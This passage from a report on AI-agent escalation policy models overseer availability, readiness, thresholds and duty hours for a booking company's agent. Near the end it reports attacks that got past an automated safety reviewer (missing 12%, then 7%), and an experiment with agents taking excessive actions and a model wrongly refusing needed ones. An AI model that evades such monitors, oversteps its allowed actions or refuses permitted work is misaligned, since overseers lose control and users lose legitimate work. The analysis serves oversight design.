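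| Availability, *a* | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Readiness, *r* | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Harm if the agent proceeds | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Harm if the agent stops | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Calls a month | 30 | 100 | 600 | 30 |
| Calls a month that nobody answers in time | 18 | 20 | 30 | Fewer than 1 |

If the overseer keeps her ordinary hours, the middle escalation rate leads to less harm than a low or high one under either default. If the default is for the agent to proceed without an answer, the company can do just as well by keeping the rate low and paying someone to be on duty, which reduces harm from 0.76 to 0.42. Paying for even better cover would help little, because most of the remaining harm comes from the 30% of dangerous cases that the agent never escalates.

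But if the agent stops when it gets no answer, putting an overseer on duty increases harm from 0.34 to 0.40, because she wrongly approves 15% of dangerous cases that the agent would not have acted on in her absence. Her readiness would have to rise to about 0.94 to cancel this increase.

With ten dangerous cases a month, a duty overseer would prevent about 17 stoppages but allow about 0.6 more cases to do harm. Even without counting her wages, the company benefits only if one harmful case costs it less than about 29 stoppages. A company whose agent can stop cheaply and safely should therefore train its overseers before extending their hours.

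The inputs must be the values for dangerous cases. If the booking company's dangerous steps mostly happen at night, *a* should be its out-of-hours figure of 0.30, not its monthly average of 0.80.

### Time budgets and duty hours

The company should begin with the time budgets, because it can't tell whether an overseer counts as available until it knows how soon an answer is needed. Besanson calls escalation without a bound "deferred autonomy" rather than human oversight, and would require every escalation rule to state how long the action can still be reversed.

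Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, suggest specifying in advance where a person must review an action, where the agent may ask for a review, and where neither is necessary. The booking company might sort its agents' work like this:

| Situation | Time budget | Who answers | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments fail while the site is open | 10 minutes | Someone on duty at all hours | Close the payment page |
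| The agent is about to delete customer records | 140 minutes | The developer, or a duty overseer that night | Undo the move |
| The agent wants to reword a customer email | One working day | Whoever is in the office | Wait |
| The agent has to choose a layout for a report | None | Nobody | The agent decides |

A written checkpoint doesn't mean anyone will be available to review the request. When Luo and Leon-Garcia tested their prototype, a script approved every request. The tests showed that the software would pause for a review, but not how long a person would take or what they would decide.

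The company should first pay for overseer hours to cover the most serious class of escalations, where stopping the agent and letting it proceed both do damage. Closing the payment page, for example, prevents wrong charges but loses bookings every minute. Office hours cover 45 hours of the week and leave 123 uncovered. If an overseer who stays awake costs €40 an hour, covering the rest would cost €4,920 a week, which a small company may not be able to afford. Covering only the night of the database move would cost €320.

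### The threshold

The next step is to decide how sure the agent must be to act alone. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a rule from two costs. If an escalation takes €10 of someone's time and a mistake costs €500, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10/500, or 2%. The rule works only if the agent estimates that chance accurately. An agent that underestimates it by three percentage points would escalate only when the real chance exceeded 5%.

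The rule also makes no allowance for late or wrong answers. If the agent proceeds when nobody answers, a call prevents only a fraction *a*·*r* of the expected loss, so the limit becomes

10/(500 × *a* × *r*).

With few calls and ordinary hours, *a*·*r* is 0.34 and the limit is 5.9%. Having someone on duty lowers the limit to 2.4%, which makes more calls worthwhile, but more calls can reduce the overseer's readiness and change the limit again. The company therefore has to set a threshold, measure how the overseer copes, and adjust the threshold.

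Reducing false alarms can make a reviewer miss many more dangerous actions. Auto mode's reviewer has a quick filter that flags anything suspicious and a slower check that clears most of the false alarms. According to Anthropic, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

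If a company used only the quick filter and sent every flagged action to a person, *s* would rise from 0.83 to about 0.93, but the person would get 850 calls instead of 40 for every 10,000 harmless actions. If the agent proceeds when it gets no answer, this change would reduce harm only if *a*·*r* fell by less than about 11%. Anthropic's testers became about 70% less likely to refuse a dangerous command after fifty requests.

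Selecting the right cases for review can matter more than reviewing many. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which reviewers with a fixed amount of time caught about 15% more of the real problems when software selected cases for them than when they had to cover everything, with false alarms held at 1%.

The escalation threshold can also change during the day. Wang and Rachev (2026) prove in *Operating Imperfect AI* that, in their model, software should send people only the riskier cases when the queue is long and more cases when the AI becomes less reliable. They also find a limit beyond which no threshold can keep the system safe without the queue growing forever. The model assumes human reviewers never make mistakes, so the real limit probably comes sooner.

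If the company doesn't ration calls openly, tired reviewers may ration them by skipping checks, and the company would still see a normal flow of approvals. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention becomes more valuable as high-risk drafts become more common. She then lets more medium-risk drafts through unchecked, even though more of the work now deserves a close look.

### Span and timing

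The company should limit the number of agents per overseer based on how quickly she must start on a call, not how busy she looks. Suppose each agent calls at random once every hundred hours, a call takes twelve minutes on average, and she must start on 95% of calls within ten minutes. The standard formula for a single queue gives a limit of about 50 agents.

She would then be free nearly 90% of the time, but a run without accidents isn't a good reason for a manager to fill that time by raising the limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review their actions and scrutiny becomes a formality. This can start long before any particular failure gets through.

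Scheduling risky steps for when someone is already at work is often cheaper than extending the overseer's hours. The booking company's agent needed five hours to copy the records. If it had started at four in the afternoon, it would have reached the deletion step at nine, while the developer was still awake. But the site would have been shut through the early evening, so the company would have to compare the lost bookings with the €320 for a night's duty.

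If the steps can be separated, the agent can copy overnight and leave the deletion until morning. For that to work, the site would have needed to be able to reopen with both databases in place. An engineer could spend a day making that possible, and then nobody would need to be on duty at night for later moves.

### Checking before each rise in autonomy

The company should measure *s*, *a* and *r* again before it lets an agent do more on its own. It can measure availability with test calls and readiness with planted cases. To measure *s*, it can run the agent on a copy of its systems, set up situations in which the next step would be dangerous, and count how often the agent escalates. It can't get *s* from the escalation log, because the log contains only the cases that the agent escalated.

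*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends repeating an evaluation whenever the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes. Even agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's cases and 39.2% of the other's, about a third more.

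Overseers' confidence is a poor substitute for measurement. In a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent (also cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*), participants felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault.

Suppose the company gives its agent more freedom, calls become rarer, and the overseer's availability falls from 0.80 to 0.60. To keep harm at 0.42 when the agent proceeds without an answer, *s*·*r* would have to rise from 0.72 to 0.96. That is impossible with a readiness of 0.80, because *s*·*r* would reach only 0.80 even if the agent escalated every dangerous case. The company would have to restore her availability or change the default before giving the agent more freedom.

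### Relaxing approvals as the agent proves itself

Nobody can approve every step of a task with hundreds of steps. Supporters of graduated autonomy would therefore have people keep approving decisions that are risky or hard to reverse, and relax other approvals as evidence of the agent's reliability grows. Many companies have room to do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 systems already in use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

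It is hard to decide what counts as evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may keep approving requests out of habit, tiredness or a need to get on with their work. A long record of approvals can therefore look like trust even if nobody read the requests. A record of good results may also include no dangerous situations that would test the agent. If such situations arise once in 2,000 actions on average, a run of 1,000 actions has a 61% chance of including none.

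A company can test an agent in staged dangerous situations instead of counting approval clicks. It can then relax the rules for one class of action at a time and tighten them again if results get worse. But an agent can pass every test while its overseer becomes harder to reach, so the overseer also has to pass a test of her availability.

### Adding calls to keep people engaged

Another policy is to have the agent call the overseer more often than it needs to. An overseer who makes regular decisions has a reason to stay nearby and keeps her knowledge of the work fresh. FALCON gives this some theoretical support, because its simulated people do better after their first few cases. It can also set a minimum and maximum number of cases per person, although the minimum is meant to control how the work is divided, not to keep people alert.

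The extra calls use up the attention they are supposed to preserve. They also bring diminishing returns, since halving the wait in the check-in model takes four times as many calls. Zhang and colleagues assumed the warm-up in their simulations, but the curve from real radiologists shows only a decline.

Someone who favours extra calls could answer that the testers who grew careless had to rule on dozens of shell commands, far more than an agent that calls once a week would send. The kind of call also matters, since Claude Code users seem to read plans more carefully than permission requests. Reviewing one plan each morning might keep the developer in touch with the work better than approving thirty commands. No study cited here has tested this on overseers of agents that rarely call, so a company that tries it should compare availability and readiness before and after.

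### Letting software answer most calls

Automated review has performed best in direct comparisons. Anthropic argues that it should be compared with people who click through prompts, not with an ideal reviewer who reads every one. By that standard, its automated reviewer did far better than the testers, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users also completed about 25% more code changes, though keener users may have adopted it first.

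Critics can point out that Anthropic sells the product it tested, and outside testers have found weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the reviewer, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The reviewer and the agent are both AI models, so they may misunderstand a situation in the same way. Once software handles the routine questions, the overseer gets only rare, difficult ones, which she is least likely to be available to answer.

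Supporters can reply that attacks built to find failures are harder than ordinary work, and that people would have missed more. Yan's experiment still shows why software can't simply take over the remaining decisions. The model flagged all seven excessive actions. With the power to refuse, it would have stopped all of them, but also three of the eleven actions that the user's tasks required. People approved nearly all the necessary actions, but also almost half of the excessive ones.

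A company can have software refuse an action outright when the agent can easily find another way, and pass the decision to the overseer only when a mistaken refusal would do damage. Deleting a customer database is the kind of high-stakes step that Anthropic still leaves to careful human review, so the booking company would need someone awake when its agent reached that point.
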